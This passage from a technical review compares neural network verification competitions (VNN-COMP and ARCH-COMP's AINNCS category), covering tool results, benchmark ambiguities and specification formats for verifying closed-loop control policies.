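The case studies used different policies, plants and computers, so nobody can compare their running times or success rates directly. Two annual competitions give several tools the same tasks. VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, covers single passes through a network. ARCH-COMP, which is attached to a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems, has a category for closed loops called AINNCS ("artificial intelligence and neural network control systems"). The instances on which CLIPPER was compared with other tools came from this category.

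### VNN-COMP and its control tasks

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report results for seven tools on 25 benchmarks. Each benchmark is a group of related instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit, in a common file format. A tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict, loses 150 for an incorrect one and gets none for an unknown. Teams must finalise their tools' settings before the organisers publish the final instances, and all tools run on rented computers of equal cost.

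The organisers usually don't know the right answers. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. They cannot check a "verified" verdict this way, so every instance in one benchmark has a deliberately hidden violation, and any tool that returns "verified" on one of them probably has a bug.

Because of rounding, some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the competition twice, the second time accepting violations within a tolerance of 0.000001. This raised the number of incorrect results from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, which relies on sampling and can return "verified" without a proof. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, settled 2,575 instances and had no incorrect results under either rule.

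Several of the 2025 benchmarks came from control. The one for ACAS Xu has 186 instances: four properties checked on all 45 networks and six more on one network each. Some instances originally took days to check, and the competition now allows 116 seconds for each. All the instances are step-wise, so none would reveal the collisions that Bak and Tran found by following the same networks over whole encounters.

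The LinearizeNN benchmark comes from one part of a closed-loop proof. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replaced the neural network that controls a taxiing aircraft with a set of linear formulas, each approximating the network in its own region to within a stated error. A verification tool has to prove that the network stays within that error. If the proof succeeds, an analysis of the whole loop can use the formulas in place of the network.

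A "verified" result on the cersyve benchmark covers unlimited time. The benchmark contains nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each task combines the policy, the plant's dynamics and a learned certificate into a single network. For every state in a bounded region, the tool must prove that the certificate accepts only states that meet the safety constraint and that the control loop never leaves the set of accepted states. LSNC-ReLU is a similar benchmark that uses a Lyapunov function for a quadrotor moving in two dimensions. It replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network, so a proof covers only that learned model.

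In both benchmarks, a violation shows that the certificate is invalid, but the policy may still be safe. These single-pass tasks can be used to answer questions about whole trajectories, but someone has to find a certificate first, whereas AINNCS tools start with only the policy and the plant.

### Four tools on twelve benchmarks

AINNCS began in 2019 with three tools and five benchmarks. Earlier participants include Verisig, the tool used on the racing car. Since 2023 the organisers have run every entry on the same server. Five tools took part in 2025, with 12 benchmarks carried over from the year before (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). The results of the eighth edition appeared in July 2026 (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The benchmarks were the same, but NNV, one of the five tools from 2025, did not take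 part.

The organisers call the competition friendly and do not rank the tools, so there are no points and no penalties for errors. Teams also know every instance in advance and can adjust their settings to each one, as CORA's developers did for all benchmarks. The times are therefore those that developers achieve with their own tools, and someone applying a tool to a new policy may need much longer.

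The table gives the 2026 results in seconds. A number alone means "verified", and a dash means the team reported no result. VerticalCAS, the twelfth benchmark, follows later because it needs a longer explanation.

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| TORA, stay within limits | 9.0 | 2.9 | – | 65.6 |
| TORA, reach a goal (tanh policy) | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
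| TORA, reach a goal (sigmoid policy) | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.6 | falsified, 0.03 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" policy | unknown, 5.6 | 67.3 | – | 824.7 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" policy | falsified, 5.6 | falsified, 1.2 | – | falsified, 0.4 |
| Airplane | falsified, 6.8 | falsified, 6.1 | – | falsified, 1.9 |
| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | conflicting reports, 0.9 | 7.2 |
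| Quadrotor | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | – | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95.0 | – | – | unknown |
| Navigation, standard policy | 411.6 | 134.9 | – | unknown |
| Navigation, robust policy | 2.3 | 22.5 | 32.6 | 7.6 |
| Cart-pole | 227.2, smaller starting set | unknown, 6.5 | – | – |

CORA has the widest coverage. It returned a definite verdict on 21 of 23 instances, counting eight variants of VerticalCAS, although its cart-pole proof covers only part of the starting set. CORA first simulates random runs. If one breaks the specification, it repeats that run with sets, because an ordinary simulation is not exact enough to prove the violation.

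CROWN-Reach decided 21 of 22 instances, including the double pendulum that CORA did not decide. It often succeeds by splitting the starting set evenly into cells, and it used 225 for that double pendulum and 1,024 for the quadrotor. The quadrotor took 58 minutes, about 100 times as long as with CORA. CROWN-Reach can use a GPU to bound the network, but the published description of the server mentions only a 64-core processor and its memory, so a machine with a GPU might narrow the gap.

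JuliaReach decided 15 of 18 instances. It spent 66 seconds on the first TORA instance analysing 240 boxes one after another, though they could be analysed in parallel. The same instance took 232 seconds in 2025, and the time for the "less robust" double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14. JuliaReach's developers had rewritten the code for Taylor models, partly because updates to the Julia compiler had slowed down the old version, so some of the improvement may only restore speed the tool had lost.

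immrax has results for six instances and the shortest time on five of them. But its times are not comparable with the others, because it analyses a loop in which the policy acts continuously instead of at fixed intervals.

Whenever two of the tools CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach reached a definite verdict on the same instance, their verdicts matched. The set of solved instances has hardly changed since 2025, and the most notable progress is that JuliaReach became faster.

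### Docking, cart-pole and other hard instances

No tool has solved spacecraft docking. The specification limits the speed at which one spacecraft may move relative to another over 40 seconds:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

with the speed in metres per second and the distance in metres. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this formula, the only nonlinear specification in the suite. The numbers also leave little room for error. At the nearest starting point, both position coordinates are 70 m, so the distance is 99 m and the limit is 0.403 m/s. The fastest start has 0.28 m/s in each direction, or 0.396 m/s overall. The margin is 0.007 m/s, less than 2% of the speed, and even a small over-approximation can use it up.

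JuliaReach did verify the specification when the range of each starting velocity was halved. The fastest starting speed is then 0.198 m/s, which is below 0.2 m/s and so within the limit at any distance. But the formula is probably not the only obstacle. CORA's developers report that their calculated set grew rapidly over time, although the simulated runs looked stable.

Cart-pole is difficult because the policy acts every 0.02 seconds and the specification applies from 8 to 10 seconds, so a tool has to follow the loop for 500 decisions. No other benchmark needs more than 50. The cart's position and the pole's angle start anywhere within ±0.1 and must end up within ±0.001. After 400 steps, an over-approximation that would be harmless in another benchmark can easily exceed this target.

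CORA succeeded after its developers shrank the starting set's radius to 40% of the original in each dimension. With four state variables, this leaves 2.6% (0.4⁴) of the original volume. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" on an instance listed as "Balancing", which is almost certainly cart-pole.

Smaller starting sets can make the results look better than they are. JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor from the official starting set, where six state variables range over ±0.4. It succeeded in about 10 seconds when those ranges were cut to ±0.004, which makes the set's volume a trillion times smaller because the cut applies in six dimensions. The official table correctly lists the full instance as "unknown", but the time listed beside it is for the smaller set.

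The two navigation policies steer a simulated robot that has to avoid an obstacle and be at its goal after six seconds. They differ only in training. The standard policy learned by ordinary reinforcement learning. For the robust policy, the training algorithm updated the network using whole sets of uncertain states instead of single states. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the standard policy, but only 2 seconds to verify the robust one. JuliaReach and immrax verified only the robust policy.

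The size of the benefit depends on the verifier. CORA verified the robust policy 181 times as fast as the other policy, while CROWN-Reach verified it 6 times as fast. Members of the CORA team helped develop this training method, which may be why it suits CORA's way of calculating so well. The comparison covers only one policy of each kind, so it cannot show how reliably such training helps.

### One benchmark name, several problems

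In the single pendulum benchmark, the policy applies a torque at the pivot. The pendulum starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright, and its angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified this for a sampled policy, which sets the torque every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant in between. immrax treated the policy as adjusting the torque continuously and found a violation, because from the largest starting angle and speed the pendulum takes more than 0.5 seconds to get within 1 radian of upright.

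Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on a third version, the discrete-time Euler form of each benchmark, and report that the single pendulum violates its specification there too.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the pendulum starts at 1.175 radians and is moving away from upright at 0.2 radians per second, and the policy accelerates it back at a constant 2.2 radians per second squared. After half a second it is at

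1.175 + 0.2 × 0.5 − ½ × 2.2 × 0.5² = 1.000

which just meets the deadline. An Euler step moves the pendulum at the speed it had when the step began, so it lags behind the true motion. After ten steps of 0.05 seconds, the Euler version is at 1.0275 radians and has missed the deadline. The real policy's torque is not constant, but an error of this size is enough to reverse a close verdict.

Akinwande and colleagues also mark the two TORA instances with a goal as failing in discrete time, whereas CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified both in continuous time. Akinwande and colleagues rely on sampled trajectories, which they say only suggest failure for goals of this kind. One likely cause is that the swings grow in the Euler version. Another is that the discrete version checks for the goal only every half second. In the goal region the cart moves at 0.6 to 0.9 units per second, so it covers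 0.3 to 0.45 units between checks and can cross the region, which is 0.3 units wide, without being inside at any check.

The change to discrete time can affect how hard a benchmark is to verify without changing whether the property holds. In the competition, CORA verified attitude control in 5 seconds and the quadrotor in 33 seconds. In Akinwande and colleagues' discrete-time test, CORA was inconclusive on both.

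For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as falsified in their table but describe it as verified in the accompanying text. A later passage supports the table, since it names attitude control as one of the benchmarks where continuous feedback leads to a different outcome. In 2025, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also noted a disagreement on this benchmark. The benchmark's description may have contributed to the confusion, because it requires the system to avoid an unsafe set but states the aim as showing that this requirement does not hold. The other three tools verified that it does hold.

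The names of the double pendulum policies are misleading in a different way. All three tools that tried the "more robust" policy falsified it, and two tools verified the "less robust" one, but these verdicts do not show which policy is better because the specifications differ. The "less robust" policy has to keep all four state variables between −1.7 and 2 for one second, and the "more robust" policy has to keep them between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds.

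Unicycle includes a small disturbance to the car's speed. JuliaReach models it as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover a disturbance that changes during the run. The specification does not rule out such changes, since it gives only the disturbance's limits.

VerticalCAS has the largest gap between the published requirement and what the tools checked. One aircraft is about 130 ft above another and descending. Once per second, a network advises the pilot, who then chooses one of several accelerations. The difference in altitude must stay above 100 ft for ten seconds, whatever the pilot chooses. The organisers allow a tool to check instead only the case where the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, or the case where the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together. All three tools that entered checked only one or both of these cases.

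| Initial rate of descent | Middle acceleration | Acceleration towards the other aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | verified | verified |
| 22.5 ft/s | verified | falsified |
| 25.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified |
| 28.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified |

A "falsified" verdict also applies to the full requirement, because the requirement allows the pilot to make those choices. A "verified" verdict does not prove that the full requirement holds. The acceleration that brings the aircraft closest in the next second may lead to a better advisory later, so a different sequence of choices could be worse over ten seconds.

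The networks are not at fault in the last two rows, because no advisory could have met the requirement. If the aircraft starts 129 ft above the other and descends at 25.5 ft/s, the strongest upward acceleration in the benchmark is too weak to prevent a violation. That acceleration is a third of gravity, or 10.7 ft/s². Even if the pilot applies it immediately, the difference in altitude falls to 108.9 ft after one second and 99.5 ft after two. A faster descent would reduce it further. When the violation occurs, the aircraft are still 23 seconds from meeting, so it is not a near collision.

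### How close the suite is to reinforcement learning

Sasaki and colleagues name reinforcement learning as the training method for only two of the 12 benchmarks, docking and navigation. Both pendulums and the airplane use behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to imitate another controller's recorded actions. The attitude control policy imitates a known control law, and the unicycle policy imitates model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a few steps ahead with a model of the plant. The report does not give a training method for the quadrotor, cart-pole and VerticalCAS, so some of those policies may also come from reinforcement learning.

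A verifier checks the finished network, so a proof is valid however the network was trained. But training affects how hard the proof is, as the navigation policies show. A network trained to imitate a smooth control law may also have fewer abrupt changes in its output than one trained by trial and error. Results on networks trained by imitation are therefore weak evidence of how well a tool will verify policies trained by reinforcement learning.

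The networks have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. That is large enough for many policies for simulated control tasks, which have only two hidden layers of 64 or 256 units. The inputs are a greater limitation. Every policy in the suite receives at most 12 physical quantities, while many reinforcement learning policies work from camera images or dozens of lidar rays. The suite also has no policies with memory or random action choices, and no specifications about probabilities.

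The horizons range from 0.4 seconds for one double pendulum to 40 seconds for docking. In adaptive cruise control, the car in front starts at 32 m/s, brakes at about 2 m/s² after a short delay, and would take about 16 seconds to stop. The specification covers only the first five seconds, and the car is still travelling at about 23 m/s (83 km/h) when they end, so a proof does not establish that the following car can stop in time.

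The competition's cart-pole benchmark runs for 500 steps of 0.02 seconds, which is also the maximum episode length in the widely used CartPole-v1 training task, although the two differ in physics and specification. It is the only benchmark in the suite with a horizon typical of a training episode, and no tool has verified it for the whole starting set.

The suite is also small. CORA's results cover 23 instances, eight of which are variants of one VerticalCAS encounter. Most plants come with a single policy and starting set. If a tool fails on the quadrotor, the cause could be the 12 state variables, the policy or the width of the starting set. Varying one of these at a time would separate their effects, as the navigation benchmark does for training.

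### What other suites measure

ARCH-COMP also has a falsification category. Tools receive simulation models and requirements in temporal logic, and search for an input that makes the model violate a requirement. The organisers compare how often each tool succeeds and how many simulations it needs. A few of the models contain neural network controllers, including one for a levitating magnet and a recurrent one for a steam condenser. These tasks involve whole trajectories, but failing to find a violation does not prove that the requirement always holds.

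The category for stochastic models covers plants affected by random disturbances, which AINNCS leaves out. Most of its tasks involve computing the probability that a system stays safe or reaches a target, or constructing a controller that makes this probability high. Most do not involve verifying a given neural policy.

QComp compares probabilistic model checkers, including Storm, on a shared collection of Markov chains, Markov decision processes and related models. The models are written out in full and contain no neural networks. QComp's results can indicate how quickly a checker would solve a chain that COOL-MC has built from a policy, but in Gross and Spieker's tests, building the chain took most of the time.

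Safety-Gymnasium's tasks are the closest to reinforcement learning. Simulated robots have to reach goals or push objects while avoiding hazards, and at each step the environment returns a reward for progress and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. Researchers use it to compare training algorithms by their policies' average reward and average cost. Neither average proves that a policy is safe. A policy with a low average cost may still cause a little harm in many episodes or severe harm in a few.

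Even zero cost over 100 independent test episodes would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 3% of episodes from the same distribution incur any cost. The physics simulator behind these tasks computes contacts between bodies numerically, but existing reachability tools take a compact set of equations as input. To prove a Safety-Gymnasium policy safe, one would first have to write a simpler model of the robot and its surroundings, and then show that the simulator's behaviour stays within that model's limits.

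## Why there is still no standard benchmark

Marzari and colleagues compare many step-wise tools in their survey but no multi-step ones. They explain that multi-step verification lacks standardized benchmarks, which they attribute to "fundamental difficulties in modeling dynamics, uncertainty, and temporal specifications" rather than an oversight of their own. They describe these difficulties but give no evidence that they caused the lack of benchmarks. The AINNCS suite, now in its eighth edition, suggests that at least some of these difficulties can be overcome.

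### What the survey could compare

The survey first compares tools that check whether small sensor errors can make a policy choose a wrong action. The comparison covers fully connected ReLU policies for ACAS Xu, CartPole, LunarLander and Dubin's rejoin, in which an aircraft must join another in formation. Many tools performed about equally on ACAS Xu. On the other tasks, exact solvers fell behind bound propagation as the number of instances grew.

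The second comparison covers tools that map the unsafe region, meaning all the inputs for which a policy picks an unsafe action. An exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the whole region for VerticalCAS (VCAS). Approximate methods found most of it far sooner, and the table shows how much two of them found.

| Task | PREMAP | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
| CartPole | 75.5% in 32 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
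| LunarLander | 75.1% in 85 s | 75.6% in 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | 78.7% in 656 s | 90.1% in 66 s |

RF-ProVe gives up soundness for this speed and had an error of up to 0.3%, while PREMAP had no error. Every task in the table normally runs in a closed loop, but the tests stop after one decision.

Only three methods in the survey's table are labelled "multi-step". One uses Lyapunov functions, one monitors a policy while it runs, and one handles temporal logic in a Markov decision process. Their jobs are so different that comparing their performance would make little sense. The table also omits the reachability method of Everett and colleagues, which the survey's text presents as a representative multi-step approach. It labels NNV 2.0 step-wise, although NNV also analyses closed loops and entered AINNCS in 2025. The table therefore has few multi-step methods partly because of how Marzari and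 colleagues filled it in.

### Does AINNCS count?

The survey doesn't mention ARCH-COMP or AINNCS in its text or reference list, so readers can't tell whether Marzari and colleagues rejected the suite or missed it. An overview by Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), does name AINNCS as the competition category for neural networks that control physical systems. Another overview, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), recommends the AINNCS report as a survey of recent techniques.

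There is a good case that AINNCS is a standard, though a narrow one. Several tools have run the same 12 benchmarks on the same server two years in a row, and the networks, plants and code are public. Researchers outside the competition also test their methods on it, as was done for CLIPPER. AINNCS and the survey both include cart-pole and VerticalCAS. Marzari and colleagues count ACAS Xu among their reinforcement learning policies, although its networks approximate a table produced by dynamic programming. By a definition that broad, much of AINNCS would count too.

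The case against the suite is that it differs from what people use reinforcement learning for. Sasaki and colleagues describe only the docking and navigation policies as trained with reinforcement learning. Only Unicycle has an outside disturbance, and only VerticalCAS leaves choices to a person. In the other ten benchmarks, only the starting state is uncertain. The survey models the environment as a Markov decision process, which assigns a probability to each possible next state, but none of the 12 benchmarks has such probabilities. The suite also has nothing comparable to a camera-based driving policy.

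The second case is stronger for reinforcement learning as a whole, but it doesn't make the survey's claim correct as written, because a shared suite exists for small controllers with known equations. The field lacks one for the kinds of policies and environments that reinforcement learning researchers usually work with.

### Testing the explanations

A benchmark needs a model of a car that everybody uses, even if it isn't the right one, so disagreement about plant models explains less than it seems to. AINNCS has already fixed 12 sets of equations. Choosing a model is harder when the environment includes camera images or other drivers. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists finding correct and useful abstractions of the learning environment as a current challenge for reinforcement learning. Marzari and colleagues also ask whether a guarantee should cover the policy, one closed loop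 or a whole range of environments. These problems could explain why the AINNCS suite is narrow, though neither source shows that they stopped anyone from building a broader one.

A more practical problem is that tools give different kinds of guarantees under uncertainty. One tool may prove that no disturbance within set limits causes a crash. Another may show with 99% confidence that at most 1% of random runs crash. Neither result is strictly better, because the first covers the worst case and the second can cover plants that no prover can handle. ARCH-COMP avoids the problem by putting stochastic models in a separate category.

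VNN-COMP ranks tools that prove their verdicts alongside tools that may not. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that SobolBox can still return "verified" without a proof, and that NNV has an optional method with only probabilistic guarantees. A correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool that guesses "verified" gains on average if it is right more than 150/160, or 93.75%, of the time. In practice it can be wrong more than 6.25% of the time and still gain, because the organisers only notice a false "verified" if another tool finds a counterexample. A closed-loop competition with the same scoring would reward a tool for simulating a policy a few hundred times and then declaring it safe.

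The lack of a common specification language is a weaker explanation. Manganaris and colleagues describe several formalisms, including LTL, STL and automata, which differ in what they can express. But 11 of the 12 AINNCS benchmarks only require linear conditions on the state to hold throughout a time window or at some moment in it. The exception is docking, whose speed limit depends on a square root. A small part of STL would cover all 12, so the benchmark designers could have agreed on a notation without settling which temporal logic is best.

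A benchmark can also work when the correct verdicts are unknown. When a tool in VNN-COMP claims a violation, the organisers check the input behind the claim. They tightened this check in 2026, so the input must now meet its constraints exactly, while the output may miss its constraint by up to 0.0001. A near miss still earns full points, but the organisers can't use it to penalise another tool that returned "verified".

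Checking a counterexample is harder in a closed loop because small numerical differences can grow from step to step, so the same starting state may lead to a crash in one simulator but not in another. A competition could require tools to support every "falsified" verdict with a set-based enclosure of the violating run, like those that CORA and JuliaReach already compute.

The best-documented obstacle is that researchers change the task to fit their tools, as when immrax lets the policy act continuously. CORA and JuliaReach needed custom programs for VerticalCAS, which switches between several networks in discrete time. For CLIPPER, Akinwande and colleagues changed the time steps and also the policy in TORA. The applied control in TORA is the network's output minus 10, and they made this subtraction part of the policy.

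Some of this work is needed because the tools use different programming languages. Daggitt and colleagues point out that automated closed-loop tools implement the whole analysis in one language, such as MATLAB for CORA. The AINNCS organisers share plants in plain form, such as MATLAB functions, and expect participants to extract the equations. JuliaReach is written in Julia and immrax in JAX, a Python library, so their developers have to rewrite the equations, which takes time and can introduce mistakes.

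Sasaki and colleagues expect a standard format to make it easier for new tools to enter. In 2026, AINNCS had four tools, while VNN-COMP, which has such a format, had 13. But closed loops are harder to verify, and fewer groups may work on them, so this comparison can't show how much the format matters.

### What plain text leaves open

AINNCS distributes its networks in ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, but its specifications are still plain text. The published descriptions contain several passages that are ambiguous or that a computer would reject.

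- In VerticalCAS, the text has the time until the aircraft meet fall by one second per step, but the printed equation makes it rise.
- VerticalCAS also has an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/s, which is faster than sound. The unit is almost certainly feet per minute, which makes it 25 ft/s. The pilot stops accelerating once the aircraft complies, so the unit affects the trajectory. From a descent of 19.5 ft/s, an aircraft accelerating upwards at a third of gravity reaches 25 ft/s in about four seconds, but it would not get near 1,500 ft/s in the ten seconds of the task.
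- In cart-pole, the formula for the pole's moment of inertia gives 0.0101 kg·m² and the list of constants gives 0.0105. The difference changes the pole's angular acceleration by 4%.

If the shared code settles these points, then the code defines the benchmark, and anyone who works from the report alone may verify a different system.

Step-wise specifications can contain the same kind of mistake. Marzari and colleagues define Y as the set of unsafe outputs, but the formula in their robot example describes the safe ones, where "left" or "right" scores higher than "forward". A tool that applied the formula as written would report a violation whenever the robot correctly turned away from the obstacle.

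### VNN-LIB and its new version

VNN-LIB is the specification format for VNN-COMP. A VNN-LIB file lists conditions on a network's inputs and outputs that together describe a violation, and a separate ONNX file holds the network. If no input meets all the conditions, the property holds.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists the faults of the first version. It had no formal syntax, so tools accepted incompatible variants. It also had no formal definition of what a file means and no way to state whether numbers are exact or rounded, and it assumed a single network with one input and one output. Cordeiro and colleagues add that the files can be extremely long. A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics fills a couple of thousand lines for a network with 792 inputs.

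Version 2.0 fixes the syntax and the meaning, and it allows several networks in one file. A declaration called "equal-to" marks one network as a copy of another, so a tool can reuse its analysis of one for the other. All 24 benchmarks in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 came with a 2.0 version, and the organisers want to switch to it completely next year.

The format has no operators for time and no differential equations, but it can describe a short discrete-time loop using copies of a network. An example is the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5u(t) with a starting state between −1 and 1. After a line with the version number, the following file encodes the question of whether the state can exceed 2 after two steps.

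```
(declare-network first
  (declare-input X0 real [1])
  (declare-output U0 real [1]))
(declare-network second
  (equal-to first)
  (declare-input X1 real [1])
  (declare-output U1 real [1]))
(assert (>= X0[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X0[0] 1.0))
(assert (== X1[0] (+ X0[0] (* 0.5 U0[0]))))
(assert (> (+ X1[0] (* 0.5 U1[0])) 2.0))
```

The third assertion closes the loop by setting the second input to the state that follows from the first action. Every further step needs another copy of the policy and another equation. The language supports addition, subtraction and multiplication but not cosine, which most vehicle models need. A benchmark could avoid this limit by supplying the plant's one-step rule as a second ONNX file, since some networks in VNN-COMP already contain trigonometric functions.

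The rule for counterexamples would probably also need to change. In the file above, the second input must exactly equal a number that depends on the first output. If the organisers' computer rounds that output slightly differently, the equality fails. Most genuine counterexamples would then count only as near misses, and the organisers could not use them to penalise a false "verified".

VNN-LIB 2.0 cannot yet describe plants in continuous time. Cordeiro and colleagues write that verifying such systems requires specifications with continuous variables and differential equations, and the VNN-LIB 2.0 grammar has no extension for these. Sasaki and colleagues leave a similar format for AINNCS to future work and suggest putting the feedback connection, the control period and the specification in a single file.

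Akinwande and colleagues already use something close to this on paper. They describe every task with the same 11 items, including the starting set, the disturbances, the policy, the length of a step, the number of steps, and the sets to reach and avoid. These items are enough because the tasks run in discrete steps. A continuous-time version would also have to state what the action does between decisions.

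VNN-LIB 2.0 has a feature that would be particularly useful for closed loops. According to *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, the standard defines subsets of the language and a common command for tools to report which subsets they support. With a similar system, immrax could report that it handles only continuous feedback, and the organisers could list its results separately from verdicts on a different problem.

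### One instance written out

The navigation task is a good test for a format because it combines an obstacle, a goal and a nonlinear plant. The table gives a complete instance for the policy trained by standard reinforcement learning. Sasaki and colleagues provide all the numbers. The table adds three things that a standard would need: the wording of the hold rule, the explicit "none" for disturbances, and the last two rows.

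| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Policy file | ONNX network with inputs x, y, θ, ν; two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs; two tanh outputs u₁ and u₂ between −1 and 1 |
| Equations | dx/dt = ν cos θ, dy/dt = ν sin θ, dθ/dt = u₁, dν/dt = u₂ |
| Control period | 0.2 s |
| Hold rule | The policy reads the exact state at 0, 0.2, 0.4 s and so on; each action takes effect at once and stays constant until the next |
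| Starting set | x and y each between 2.9 and 3.1; θ = 0; ν = 0 |
| Disturbance | None |
| Horizon | 6 s, or 30 decisions |
| Specification | From 0 to 6 s, never 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ y ≤ 2 together; at 6 s, x and y both between −0.5 and 0.5 |
| Accepted as "verified" | A proof for every starting state and every moment, including those between decisions |
| Accepted as "falsified" | A starting state, with an enclosure of its trajectory that proves the violation |

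Here x and y are the robot's position, θ is its heading and ν is its speed. In STL, the specification is

□[0,6] ¬(1 ≤ x ≤ 2 ∧ 1 ≤ y ≤ 2) ∧ ◇[6,6] (|x| ≤ 0.5 ∧ |y| ≤ 0.5)

The robot starts near (3, 3) and the goal is centred on (0, 0). The straight line between them passes through the middle of the obstacle, so the robot has to go around it.

The interval [6,6] requires the robot to be in the goal at exactly six seconds, but in the TORA tasks with a goal, the system may reach it at any time within the limit. A tool that applied that looser rule to the navigation task would accept a robot that crossed the goal after five seconds and drove on. Even the official version doesn't require the robot to stop, so a policy could pass by having it drive through the goal at speed at the six-second mark.

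The hold rule also affects the motion. The robot can turn at up to 1 radian per second, so its heading can change by up to 0.2 radians, or 11°, before the policy reacts. A policy that acts continuously would correct the robot's course during that time.

Converting the task to Euler steps would make the calculated position lag behind the true one, as it did for the pendulum. On a straight path, the lag is half the control period times the gain in speed. If a robot starts at rest and reaches the goal at 1 unit per second, its calculated position ends up 0.1 units behind, a fifth of the distance from the centre of the goal to its edge. If the tool also checks for the obstacle only at each decision, a robot moving at 2 units per second covers 0.4 units between checks and could cut across a corner of the obstacle without the tool detecting it.

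The instance gives a range of starting positions but no probabilities for them, so a probabilistic answer such as "fails in at most 1% of runs" has no meaning yet. Adding a uniform distribution would fix that, and enough random runs without a failure could then support the 1% limit. Such a result belongs in a separate column, because it can hold even if the robot always crashes from a small region of starting states.

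### Keeping old tasks or adding new ones

Sasaki and colleagues kept the 12 benchmarks because several are still unsolved and a stable suite lets people track progress. With the suite unchanged, they could tell that JuliaReach had become several times faster on some tasks. They also argue that larger networks, richer plants and harder specifications would drive the next phase of development.

A fixed benchmark suite becomes less informative as developers learn its tasks, because they can adjust a tool to 12 known tasks without making it better at new ones. But replacing the whole suite every year would make it impossible to tell whether a lower success rate came from weaker tools or harder tasks.

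VNN-COMP uses both old and new benchmarks. Eight of its 30 benchmarks in 2026 have that year in their names, while ACAS Xu remains in the set. One of the tools entered in 2026, SuperSimple, searches for a counterexample, tries one basic kind of bound propagation and then stops. If it solves nearly every instance of a benchmark, that benchmark has become too easy to separate good tools from mediocre ones. AINNCS has no equivalent tool, although a basic interval method would be easy to enter.

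New tools can also be built quickly when the format is fixed. A team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to build vibecheck, the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026, in two months. The team included Stanley Bak, an experienced developer of verification tools, so a beginner might not manage the same. But machine-readable files and verdicts that a program can compare probably make this way of working much easier. It would be harder with AINNCS, where an AI programming tool might copy the wrong sign from a printed equation and nothing would reveal the mistake.

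AINNCS could keep its 12 tasks and add graded versions of them. Docking and cart-pole are unsolved at full size, but tools have verified both from smaller starting sets. The organisers could record the largest starting set that each tool can verify instead of only "unknown", as Xie and Alanwar did when they compared Chebyshev and Taylor polynomials. This would show progress before anyone solves the full task.

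For reinforcement learning, the easiest addition would be more policies for the existing plants. The organisers could train 20 cart-pole policies with a standard algorithm, changing only the random seed, and release half of them after the teams have submitted their tools. This would need no new equations and would show whether a tool can verify reinforcement learning policies in general or only the one its developers had practised on.
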